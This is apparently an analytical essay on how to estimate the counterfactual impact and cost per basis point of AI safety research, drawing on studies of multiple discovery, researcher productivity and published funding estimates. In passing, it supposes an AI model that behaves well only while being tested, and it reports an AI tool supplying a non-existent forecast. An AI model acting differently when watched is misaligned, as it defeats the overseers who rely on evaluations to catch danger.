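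In practice, nobody knows how long the next discoverer would have taken. A simple model gives both the next discoverer and the dangerous system a constant chance of turning up each year. The chance that the system comes first is then:

> average wait for the next discoverer / (average wait for the next discoverer + average wait for the system)

| Average wait for the next discoverer | Average wait for the system is 5 years | Average wait for the system is 20 years |
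|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% | 2% |
| 2 years | 29% | 9% |
| 10 years | 67% | 33% |
| 40 years | 89% | 67% |

These percentages can serve as the fourth factor in the impact equation, the share that would not have happened anyway. They rise as the danger gets nearer, and proportionally most for short speed-ups. If the average wait for the system falls from 20 years to five, a six-month speed-up becomes almost four times as valuable, but a 40-year speed-up only a third more.

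A speed-up is worth more if other work is waiting for the result. Suppose five other projects, each with a finding as useful as the deception method, can't begin without it. All six results then arrive six months earlier, and the speed-up is worth 60 basis points instead of 10. But if those five projects are also waiting for chips that won't arrive for a year, the early result doesn't bring them forward. A speed-up is worth much less if nobody will need the result for a long time. If a method only matters for systems at least eight years away, having it ready in one year instead of two makes no direct difference.

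### How often scientists duplicate each other

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently, and Merton later collected more than 260. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, filed for a patent on the telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Such lists show that duplication happens, but not how often, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made. Merton (1963) also pointed out, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that we know who made each discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so we can't say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery nearly certain.

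More recent studies start with all the work in a field and count the duplicates. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy puts the rate of duplication for academic papers at about 2–3%. One of his sources is a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, in which 63% said that a rival had beaten them to a result at some point in their careers. Only 1.2% said this had already happened with their current project. If people are halfway through a project on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%.

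The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore identify when two teams had independently worked out the structure of the same or a very similar protein. About 5% of 67,297 projects were in such a race. In one, teams in California and Leiden finished within a week of each other, but the California team published two months earlier.

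Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The biologists' average estimate was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. An evaluator who asks researchers how close their competitors were may therefore underestimate how much time the work saved.

Clancy uses the 2–3% to estimate what happens if a researcher drops an idea. If somebody else has that chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. For proteins, this probably understates the chance of rediscovery, because Hill and Stein's 3% covers only a few months. The same rate over a full year would be 6–17%, which would leave a 3–30% chance that nobody solves the protein in 20 years. That rate might not last, though, because a new technique can lead several teams to start at once.

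Important problems attract more rivals. The most popular group of similar proteins in the data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy suggests that if an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that no one has rediscovered it after 20 years is 12%.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter found far more duplication among about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, other people had made serious attempts or described a design that could plausibly have worked, and in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. He had to judge for himself which efforts were independent, and the list contains only inventions that turned out to matter. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley also found that inventors of important technologies nearly always had close rivals, and that many of the exceptions began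 with an accident or experimental error.

Another study, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, estimated when each major invention had become straightforward to make. Of the 60 made after 1900, three quarters appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make, and the other quarter took between 10 and 50 years.

Rediscovery can also take decades when few people are looking. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War, and some results stayed unknown to the other side for a generation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on it. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. Potter's list includes some of these and still shows a lot of duplication, though he calls this weak evidence.

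A discovery made decades early is no use if nobody notices it. A reply to Wentworth's post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* gives the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity were neglected until several other scientists rediscovered them decades later. Mendel got the credit, but genetics might have developed in much the same way without him. Merton saw some value in duplicate discoveries because a finding that several people report is more likely to be noticed. He also thought that lesser scientists would eventually make the same discoveries as a genius, but that it would take many of them. If so, losing one exceptional researcher could delay a series of results, even if others could have reached each of them.

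A newcomer can also affect how fast rivals work. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped* reports that teams in the most competitive protein races uploaded their results two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* tests a model in which the most promising projects attract the most competitors and are therefore the most rushed and the lowest in quality. Someone who joins a crowded safety problem might bring the solution forward partly by making everyone else hurry, but a rushed safeguard is more likely to have flaws.

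### Who else would do the work

None of these studies covers AI safety, so an estimator has to judge how long the next discoverer would take by considering who else has a reason to do the work. Companies lose customers if their models invent facts or ignore instructions, so they would try to fix these faults even without donors or safety researchers. They also have more staff and chips than outside groups. An outsider who works on the same faults may bring a fix forward by a few months at most. If the company then moves its own researchers to making models more capable, the outsider has in effect helped with that work.

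A fix with commercial uses may also speed up AI development, which is the harm Michael Dickens described. The risk is greatest if the fix removes the embarrassing mistakes that were delaying a powerful model's release but not the serious failures. The debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, is partly about this risk.

Companies have less reason to pay for theory about systems far more capable than today's, such as the mathematics of how an ideal agent would make decisions. Competitors can use a published theorem for free, and it may not improve any current product. So few people work on these questions that it could be decades before someone else found the same result. But the theory could also be ignored, as Mendel's work was, and it has no effect if nobody uses it before the dangerous system arrives.

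With norms and institutions, whoever acts first may change the result permanently. The world would have had a telephone in 1876 with or without Bell, but it took until 1879 to settle in his company's favour who held the rights. Suppose that outside researchers write a standard for reporting AI incidents a year before companies would have written a weaker one. The outsiders' standard would reduce the risk by 5 basis points and the companies' by 3. There is a 20% chance that the dangerous system arrives during the year gained, and a 50% chance that the outsiders' version survives after that:

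> 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1.8 basis points

The speed-up itself contributes 1 basis point, and the lasting difference between the two standards adds 0.8. If the first version were the weaker one and remained in use, the second contribution would be negative.

### Work that AI will soon be able to do

Cheap AI labour would mainly reduce the value of unusual work, because it would limit how far anyone can bring a result forward. Suppose that in two years AI agents will be able to reproduce any current safety result at little cost. A theorem that might otherwise have waited 40 years for its next discoverer would then arrive at most two years early. If the average wait for the dangerous system is five years, the chance that the system arrives while people have the theorem only because of the theorist who first proved it falls from 89% to 32%. For a result that rivals would have found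 in six months, the chance stays at 9%.

This assumes that the agents come before the danger. In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period begins when AI can automate coding, so agents that make research easy arrive at about the same time as the danger. There may then be little time to redo any research, and existing results would keep most of their value.

Chen and colleagues' agents did well on problems where people had already written scored tests, so present work of that kind is the most likely to become redundant. Work that makes the agents more useful can be more valuable if it is done early. If researchers find a reliable way to check agents' results before the agents take over the research, everything the agents do afterwards can build on it. The same method would be worth much less a year later, after people had relied on results they couldn't check.

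### Experiments and theory

Some people in AI safety argue that experiments on existing models have less counterfactual impact than theory. The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. If a company would have fixed such a fault within six months, the outside researcher's work has a share of 9% in the table, compared with 89% for a theorem that others would have proved 40 years later. The experiment would need to be about ten times as useful as the theorem to have the same counterfactual impact.

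But many experiments have no obvious customer. A model that behaves well only while people are testing it could serve its users well until it becomes dangerous. Companies have some reason to study this, but they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they will probably study it less than they should. If the next team would run the experiment two years later, the share is 29%, and the theorem's advantage falls to a factor of three.

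Theory is also less certain to be useful. Suppose half of such experiments produce results that apply to the dangerous system, but only one theorem in ten does. Multiplying these chances by the shares gives 14% for the experiment and 9% for the theorem. If agents can reproduce both in two years, the figures are 11% and 3%. These inputs are invented, and someone who thinks today's models are a poor guide to dangerous ones would choose inputs that favour the theorem. The claim about empirical work is therefore sound for faults that companies must fix to sell their models, but it is a poor reason to avoid experiments on failures that customers never see.

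## How unequal impact is among researchers

The third factor in the impact equation is how much someone achieves relative to the average. In many kinds of research, output is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few people produce a large part of the total. The factor could then be 0.1 for one person and 20 for another, whereas it would stay close to one if all researchers did about equally well.

### A lognormal example

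A common model for this is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of output is normally distributed. Output tends to follow this distribution when it is the product of several abilities. Someone who is 50% better than average at each of five skills that multiply together, such as choosing a problem and explaining the answer, produces 7.6 times as much as someone who is average at all five. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) describes how large differences can also arise in work that fails if any step goes wrong. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes 60% of such tasks, while someone who gets each right 80% of the time completes 11%.

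The inequality depends on one number, σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output:

> mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

> share produced by the top group = Φ(σ − z)

Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *z* is the cut-off for the group, which is 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. If σ is 1.5, the mean is about three times the median, and about 77% of people are below the mean. The top 10% produce 59% of the total, the top 1% produce 20%, and the bottom half produces 7%.

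### Papers, citations and companies

Published research is usually less unequal than that. Kyvik found in *Productivity differences, fields of learning, and Lotka's law* (1989) that about 20% of tenured staff at Norwegian universities produced half of all publications, and that the more productive half produced almost 85%. The pattern was similar in the sciences, medicine and the humanities. A lognormal distribution fitted to these figures has a σ between 0.8 and 1.0, so the mean is only 1.4 to 1.7 times the median. According to more recent figures from the Oslo research institute PRIO, the top 10% of Norwegian researchers received 43% of publication points in 2020, which implies a σ of 1.1.

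Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, reviewed studies of many occupations and found that the top 1%'s share of the total ranged from about 4% to over 80%, depending on what was measured. The highest figure is for the value of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator. Among physicists with long careers, the top 1% wrote 4% of the papers and received 7% of the citations.

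Daniel and Todd thought the 4% for papers was close to the figure for ordinary jobs such as cooking, where they give the top 1% a share of 3.7%. That share seems to be twice what it should be, since the spread they report for these jobs gives 1.9%. By their own figures, even the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook, so the top 1% can't average 3.7 times the mean. The gap between research and ordinary work is therefore larger than they thought.

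Nobody knows the exact shape of the tail. Some psychologists have proposed that job performance follows a *power law*, in which extreme values are more common than in a lognormal distribution. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, argue that this doesn't follow from the evidence. Daniel and Todd add that the two distributions are hard to tell apart in real data, and advise caution when extrapolating beyond the observed values. The same caution applies to any estimate that relies on a one-in-10,000 researcher.

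### Records from AI safety

Nobody has measured how much risk each AI safety researcher has removed, so the available data are about papers, citations and grants. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 people who wrote these papers, 78% appeared on only one. Similarly, a study of 17.2 million authors across science, cited in *How does prolific professors influence on the citation impact*, found that an average of 69% in each field had a single publication over nine years. Many single-paper authors are presumably students or visitors from other fields, so these counts exaggerate the inequality among full-time researchers.

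According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the major US universities it tracked. But these companies employ many researchers, so their totals don't show how unequally citations are distributed among individuals.

Rankings of individuals depend on which papers the compiler includes. A reader of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of AI safety papers, pointed out that it included one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues but omitted another from the same year with four times as many citations. The omitted paper would have topped the 2019 list. The included paper had co-authors at DeepMind, and the reader thought the selection favoured large organisations over PhD students.

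Funders have rated some of their past grants, but the ratings don't show how unequal the grants' impact was. Coefficient Giving once sorted grants meant to protect humanity's long-term future into tiers. It reported in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that 40% to 70% of its grantmaking over the previous 18 months would have met its new, higher bar. Tiers like these rank grants but don't show whether one was 10% or 100 times better than another.

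Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched the internet for the results of 23 grants. He judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected and six had done worse, and he found very little about the other six. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Because Sempere rated each grant against what people had expected of it, a small project that slightly exceeded modest hopes could get the same rating as Miles's.

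### Hindsight and prediction

Someone choosing a career or a grantee needs to know how much of the inequality in impact they could have predicted, which is always less than the inequality they see afterwards. In a lottery, for example, the results are extremely unequal even though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

The most useful evidence comes from a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, which Daniel and Todd describe. It models a paper's citations as the scientist's ability, which stays constant, multiplied by luck, which changes with every paper. Among 2,887 physicists with long careers, someone at the 99th percentile of ability gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many as the median paper. These figures imply that luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the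 logarithm of a single paper's citations.

Luck largely averages out over a career, so a long record is more informative than a single success. But when Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to predict a standard measure of their later citation record, the predictions were off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the most prolific physicists. The method also requires waiting ten years after publication to count a paper's citations, so judging someone's first six years of work takes 16 years. Almost nobody in AI safety has a record that long, because the field is so young.

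Some earlier signals are associated with later performance. In a study of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants, each extra point out of 42 was associated with 4.5% more citations later in life, so ten extra points corresponded to about 55% more. Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, though he had few cases and knew their histories when he rated them. Two large reviews of much the same data estimated the correlation between scores on general mental ability tests and job performance, one at 0.51 and the other at 0.22.

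In the table, an employer ranks applicants by a signal, such as a test score, and hires those at the top. Each entry is the average output of the people hired, as a multiple of the average applicant's. The correlation is between the signal and the logarithm of output. This correlation might be weaker in research than in the jobs those reviews covered.

| Correlation | Top 10% by signal, σ = 1.5 | Top 1% by signal, σ = 1.5 | Top 10% by signal, σ = 0.9 |
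|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 5.9 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0 (useless) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weak signal removes most of the gain from selecting applicants, especially at the very top. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1% who look best are only about twice as good as the average applicant, even though the true best 1% are 20 times as good. In this model, predicted output is also lognormal, but its σ is the σ of actual output multiplied by the correlation.

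The distribution of ability also affects how replaceable researchers are. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports simulations of applicant pools of different sizes. If ability is normally distributed, the best two applicants become more alike as the pool grows. If it is lognormal with a σ of 1, the gap between them widens, so the best candidate for a popular job can be the hardest to replace. The gap no longer widens when σ is about 0.4. An employer whose signal of ability has a correlation below 0.4 with actual ability therefore can't expect its first choice to stand out more in a larger pool, even though the truly best applicant would.

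The gap also matters less to an employer that hires many people at once. In the same simulations, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two.

### What a newcomer should expect

Someone who knows nothing about her own ability should expect to have the mean impact, not the median. With a σ of 1.5, a newcomer who bases her estimate on the median researcher's output will underestimate her expected impact by a factor of three. She will probably do less than the mean, but the small chance that she does far more raises her expected impact to the mean.

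The career calculator that assumes a 5% risk reduction per doubling leaves out that small chance. It starts from Kyvik's finding that the bottom half of tenured staff produced about 15% of the total output, or 0.3 times the average per person. It assigns a beginner 0.3 for the first two years, then 0.7, and 0.8 from the fifth year. These values describe established academics, so they are weak evidence about beginners. The path also can't describe everyone in the field, because it always stays below the average.

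A newcomer should quickly revise how much she expects to produce once she has evidence about her fit. If the signal has a correlation of 0.5 and σ is 1.5, applicants in the top tenth by this signal can expect to produce three times the average, and those in the bottom tenth a fifth of it. This 14-fold difference is larger than the tenfold difference between a 2% and a 19% risk reduction per doubling. She may also be able to learn about her fit from a few months of trial research, but no trial can measure the risk reduction per doubling.

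80,000 Hours suggests that moving from a field where someone would be at the 80th percentile to one where they would be at the 90th or 95th could multiply their expected output several times. With a σ of 1.5, actual output at those percentiles is 1.9 and 3.3 times as high as at the 80th. But if people know only their percentile on a signal with a correlation of 0.5, expected output is only 1.4 and 1.8 times as high, which could still make the move worthwhile.

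The mean is also too high an estimate for someone who gets in only because the field has expanded. If employers hire the top 10% by the same signal, their recruits average three times the output of the whole pool. The lowest-ranked recruit can expect to produce only twice the pool's average, or about two thirds as much as the average recruit. With a perfect signal, the lowest-ranked recruit would produce 38% as much as the average recruit, so better selection widens the gap between average and marginal impact.

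### Portfolios that depend on one project

Heavy tails make track records hard to interpret. Suppose each project has a 1 in 50 chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, so the expected value is about 3. A funder with ten projects has an 82% chance of no big successes, in which case its projects average 1. With exactly one big success, they average 10.9. Even with perfect measurement, the average of its ten projects will never be close to 3.

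If two funders each back ten such projects, there is a 30% chance that one has a big success and the other doesn't. The lucky funder then looks at least ten times as good, even though both choose projects equally well. Even a funder with 100 projects has a 13% chance of no big success.

*My notes on searching for outliers*, a summary of an article by Ben Kuhn, recommends looking for "maybe amazing" options rather than "probably good" ones when results are heavy-tailed, and expecting to try many before one works. In its example, a funder who follows this advice well will still see 98% of its projects achieve little. The share of grants that succeed, though easy to count, is therefore a poor measure of a portfolio's quality.

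### Why the records may mislead

Citations are a poor proxy for risk reduced. Researchers tend to cite papers that are already well known, so a small difference in quality can become a large difference in citations. Small differences can also become large differences in real output if early success brings money and staff. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis), which includes data on US research grants, notes that it is often unclear whether heavy-tailed success comes from runaway dominance or from skill that had a fair chance to accumulate. But risk reduction could be more unequal than citations if only a few safeguards are ready in time and AI companies use them.

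Shares of the total also lose their meaning if some safety work does harm. Suppose nine researchers each reduce risk by 1 unit and a tenth researcher increases it by 8. The total reduction is then 1 unit, so each of the nine has a 100% share.

Shared authorship also makes it hard to rank researchers by impact. *What holds AI safety together?* collected 200 influential AI safety papers and found 1,815 different authors, or about nine for every paper. If each author gets full credit, a mentor named on ten students' papers will look exceptionally productive. Rankings of organisations also depend on how credit is assigned. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits MATS with 48 papers and Google DeepMind with 42 when each paper belongs to one main organisation, but Google DeepMind has 107 when every author's employer counts.

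Citations remain unequal even when coauthors split the credit. Daniel and Todd cite a study of well-cited authors in the journal *Nature* that divided each paper's citations among its authors. The top 1% still had an estimated 26% of the total.

Publication records also leave out the research managers, engineers and operations staff whom productive researchers depend on. Daniel and Todd mention Boris Groysberg's book *Chasing Stars*, which argues that performance depends more on the workplace than people commonly assume. Suppose a researcher produces ten times the average at an organisation with excellent support, but would produce only four times the average without it. Shapley values are one way to divide the credit for the difference. A new group with no support staff should use the lower figure when estimating what she would produce there.

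## Published estimates per dollar and per researcher

Several people have combined these components into a single price, usually in dollars per basis point. Their figures range from $1 million to more than $70 billion, partly because some estimated what a basis point is worth and others estimated what it costs to buy one, which can be far less.

### Value and willingness to pay

In 2021, a forum user called Linch asked how much money people in effective altruism should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). NunoSempere lists some of the answers. A commenter called Khorton valued the lives of people already alive at about $5,000 each, roughly what a good global health charity spends to save one. In a population of seven billion, a basis point of extinction risk is 700,000 expected lives, which gives $3.5 billion. NunoSempere's own answer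 at the time was at least $70 billion, because he also counted future people. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point.

These figures all estimate value, not cost. They can help a donor choose between reducing existential risk and preventing malaria, but they are little help in choosing which safety project to fund. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could get an excellent pair for less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a mistake. He suspects that people have overvalued many projects by confusing value with cost. The $20 billion figure is especially easy to misread. Open Philanthropy set it as a cautious bar with research on faster responses to new pathogens in mind, and expected work on AI risk to be more cost-effective.

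The comparison with malaria also depends on when a catastrophe would come. A reader of *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* points out that a charity usually gets credit for about 40 years of life per person saved. If extinction is five years away, the person gains only five years, so the charity would have to save a life for £625 instead of £5,000 to do as much good per pound.

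Linch answered in terms of what he would be willing to pay. He was comfortable funding a project at $100 million per basis point and leaned against it at $1 billion, based mostly on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another respondent first answered $50 million, a price at which he felt sure that well-directed money could buy a basis point. He halved this to $25 million after asking himself at what price he would be glad to take money from existing projects to buy one.

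A third respondent guessed that losing $2 billion of the movement's assumed $50 billion would raise the risk from 10% to 10.13%, which works out to $154 million per basis point. He guessed that losing all $50 billion would raise it to 17%, or $71 million per basis point. By these guesses, the last $2 billion reduces risk less than half as much per dollar as the average.

Some later figures that agree with Linch's were probably copied from it. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished list of prices for effective altruist projects, calculated backwards from Linch's range. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, cites Eli Lifland's estimate of $125 to $1,250 per life saved. A basis point today is 800,000 expected lives, so his estimate comes to exactly $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. In 2022 Linch warned against basing large decisions on his numbers,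 and by then he thought the true price was more likely to be higher than lower.

### NunoSempere's thresholds

SoGive wanted prices that would settle the easy funding decisions. Some of the inputs to NunoSempere's paper are out of date, because he wrote it a few years before posting it in July 2026 and based the size of the field partly on a 2022 count.

His highest threshold is about $3 billion per basis point. He would reject any project that costs more, because even all of humanity couldn't afford to scale it up enough to remove the risk. To get this figure, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays each of them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000. Their product is $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the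 10,000 basis points.

His lowest threshold is $5.4 million. He estimates that $3 billion to $15 billion is available for reducing existential risk and divides that by a total risk of 7% to 30%. At that price, funders could remove the whole risk with the money they have, so he would fund such a project enthusiastically.

The middle threshold is his estimate of what AI safety research costs, which he gets by dividing what the field has spent on people by the risk it has removed. His midpoints are 1,700 people working for 4.6 years at $102,000 a year, or about $810 million, and a risk reduction of 14 basis points. That gives $57 million per basis point, but his published median is $27 million. The difference is probably due to the shape of his distribution for the risk removed, since he recommends beta distributions for probabilities and one fitted to his range would have a median well above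 14 basis points. The mean of his results is $94 billion because in some simulations the field has removed almost no risk.

SoGive's editors suspected that the field had removed more risk than he assumed, with fewer people and shorter careers, but at a higher cost per person. The first three differences would lower the estimated cost of reducing risk, while the higher cost per person would raise it.

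The $27 million per basis point is an average. Under the per-doubling rule, the next basis point would cost four or five times as much, or more than $100 million, which is in line with Linch's lower figure. NunoSempere would fund a project that costs less than $27 million per basis point, reasoning that the donor could otherwise buy technical research at that price. If returns have diminished this much, technical research is no longer available at that price, and the threshold is too strict.

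He also considered using ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, as a non-AI benchmark. But its research helps only if people listen to it in a crisis and somebody else puts its ideas into practice, so he found its impact hard to model too.

The reader who made the point about malaria is far more optimistic about work on slowing AI down, which he thinks is so neglected that lowering the risk by one basis point could easily cost only $1 million. At that price, $1 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, so the price could hold only for a small amount of spending unless the risk is very high.

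### Projects that might do harm

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 combinations of values from those ranges. For each combination, it also randomly sets whether the project works, does nothing or backfires.

One of the default projects is an AI safety programme costing at least $8 billion. A participant in the discussion of the model calculated that the programme would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. NunoSempere's review repeats these inputs but mistakenly converts them to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. That conversion would be correct only if the programme removed 50 percentage points of risk. If 0.6% means percentage points, the reduction is 60 basis points, and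 each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. If it instead means a relative reduction in a 10% risk, each basis point costs $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion.

The default inputs give the programme a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Otherwise, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, with the increase 30% as large as the reduction from a success. The expected benefit is proportional to 2.7% × 0.7, or 1.89%, and the expected harm to 2.7% × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.24%, so the harm cancels about an eighth of the benefit. Another commenter noted that the 0.6% figure omits this harm. Including it would raise the price to between $153 million and $383 million.

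The low chance of success reflects doubts about what money can do. Rethink Priorities' staff argued that if the technical problem is very hard, no sum may solve it, and if it is easy, the extra money won't be needed. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, there is still the political task of getting people to adopt the solution. But the staff also told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults. They had planned to supply the best available values but couldn't agree on them.

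Duffy estimated how much a $100 million project would reduce risk under twelve combinations of inputs. Each combination specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the sizes of the benefit and the harm. She rated the combinations by how many optimistic assumptions each one required. In the nine that she did not consider implausible, spending reduces risk by 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per $1 billion, so a basis point costs between $139 million and $5 billion.

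Two of Duffy's scenarios show how much the chance of harm matters. In both, a project has a 90% chance of having some effect, and a success reduces risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion. A basis point costs about $625 million if 90% of effects are good, and $1.25 billion if only 55% are. Duffy also found that a donor who is even slightly averse to making things worse would rather do nothing than fund the project with 55% good effects.

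The three scenarios she called implausible cost between $1.8 million and $18 million per basis point, and her cheapest remaining scenario costs $139 million. NunoSempere's estimate corresponds to a marginal price of over $100 million, which is close to that remaining scenario, although his average price of $27 million is closer to the ones she called implausible. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because she judged plausibility partly by what other existential risk researchers had said.

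For comparison, she estimated that a project needs to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or roughly $670 million per basis point, to do ten times as much good as malaria nets. This estimate counts only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years.

### The career calculator

The career calculator with the default of 5% per doubling was published in April 2026 by a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate. It estimates a marginal effect. With a 0.75% probability of catastrophe and 15,000 researcher-years of total effort, one more average researcher-year removes:

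> 0.074 × 0.0075 / 15,000 = 0.000000037

This is 0.00037 basis points. At $100,000 a year, a basis point costs $270 million.

The calculator then adjusts this for a new graduate, who would have 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives and would do as much in that time as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. It assumes 30% of this work would not have happened otherwise, which its author describes as a judgement call. The graduate's career therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 53 million.

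The calculator counts 90 billion people as at stake. It assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. The author halves this to allow for a possible recovery, then adds the eight billion people alive today. On that count, the graduate saves 1,700 lives in expectation, which would cost $6.8 million through a charity that spends $4,000 per life saved. The published result is $13.6 million, twice what the stated defaults give. If only people alive today count, the $6.8 million falls to $600,000.

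The published sensitivity test is also inconsistent. Lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% should reduce the result by about 40%, from $5.1 million per working year to $3 million, but the author gives $1 million.

In May, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out a more serious error. The author had attributed the 0.75% probability to the group, but its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The forecast used for the arrival of human-level AI, supposedly from January 2026, didn't exist. The author had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. With 25%, every result is 33 times higher, and an average researcher-year reduces risk at a cost of $8 million per basis point instead of $270 million. The author warned that other inputs were likely to be wrong too, and now endorses the calculation only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply.

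An earlier forum post, from 2022, whose comments are the source of the 5%, gave a table of results for different opinions about AI and the future instead of one figure. Its author concluded that safety work looks unimportant only to someone who is confident of several things at once, for example that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help and that humanity will soon go extinct anyway. After the comment about average and marginal impact, he added a correction based on how much worse the field would do with half as many people. But much of the value in his table comes from very large future populations. As another commenter noted, estimates for pandemic work could count the same people, so the table can't show that AI safety is the better choice.

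### Five million life-years per researcher

Another estimate, from April 2026, took its author a couple of hours. His best guess is that five years of research have a 50% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 5%, and that about 500 billion years of human life are at stake. Multiplying these gives 12.5 billion life-years. Divided among 2,500 researchers, that is five million each, or one million for each year of work. At 40 years per life and 2,000 working hours per year, a researcher would save one life about every five minutes.

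This estimate is an average for the field. It treats the 5% as percentage points, since it applies the reduction to all the life at stake. If the 5% is instead a relative reduction in a 10% risk, the estimate is ten times too high, and each researcher saves half a million life-years.

If the best guess is read as percentage points, it implies that the field removes 250 basis points with 12,500 researcher-years of work. At $100,000 a year, a basis point costs $5 million. The author also made a deliberately low estimate, in which 10,000 people work for 20 years for a 1% chance of a 1% reduction. A basis point then costs $20 billion. The low estimate comes to about 40 life-years per year of work, or roughly one life.

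### Why the figures differ

The table gives the estimates in dollars per basis point. The last two were originally per researcher and are converted here at an assumed $100,000 per year of work.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Type of figure | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, 2021 | Present and future lives | Value | $70 billion or more |
| Open Philanthropy, by 2021 | $200 trillion for saving the world | Value | $20 billion |
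| Khorton, 2021 | 7 billion lives at $5,000 each | Value | $3.5 billion |
| NunoSempere, ceiling, 2026 | Largest project humanity could manage | Willingness to pay | $3 billion |
| Linch, 2021 | Gut feeling about available grants | Willingness to pay | $100 million to $1 billion |
| NunoSempere, ambitious threshold, 2026 | $3–15 billion to remove a 7–30% risk | Willingness to pay | $5.4 million |
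| Rethink Priorities, nine scenarios, 2023 | 0.2–7.2 basis points per $1 billion | Cost of a $100 million project | $139 million to $5 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, default programme, 2023 | 60 basis points for $8–20 billion | Average cost of one programme | $133 million to $333 million |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research, 2026 | Field removed 0.01–2% with 300–10,000 people | Average cost | $27 million (median) |
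| Reader's guess about slowing AI | Neglect of the work | Marginal cost | $1 million |
| Career calculator, 2026 | 5% per doubling, 0.75% risk | Marginal cost | $270 million ($8 million with a 25% risk) |
| Life-years estimate, 2026 | Field removes 2.5 percentage points | Average cost | $5 million ($20 billion in the low version) |

Even among the cost estimates, the highest is 20,000 times the lowest. Correcting for the difference between average and marginal impact changes an estimate by a factor of four or five, and varying the probability of catastrophe in the career calculator changes its result by a factor of 33, so neither is enough to explain the range.

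Most of the uncertainty in NunoSempere's price estimate comes from his guess about how much risk the whole field removes. The top of his range for that input is 200 times the bottom, compared with 33 times for the number of people and a little over two times each for salaries and career length. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, the guess about the field's total effect accounts for two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the price. The number of people accounts for most of the rest, and salaries and career length together account for 3%.

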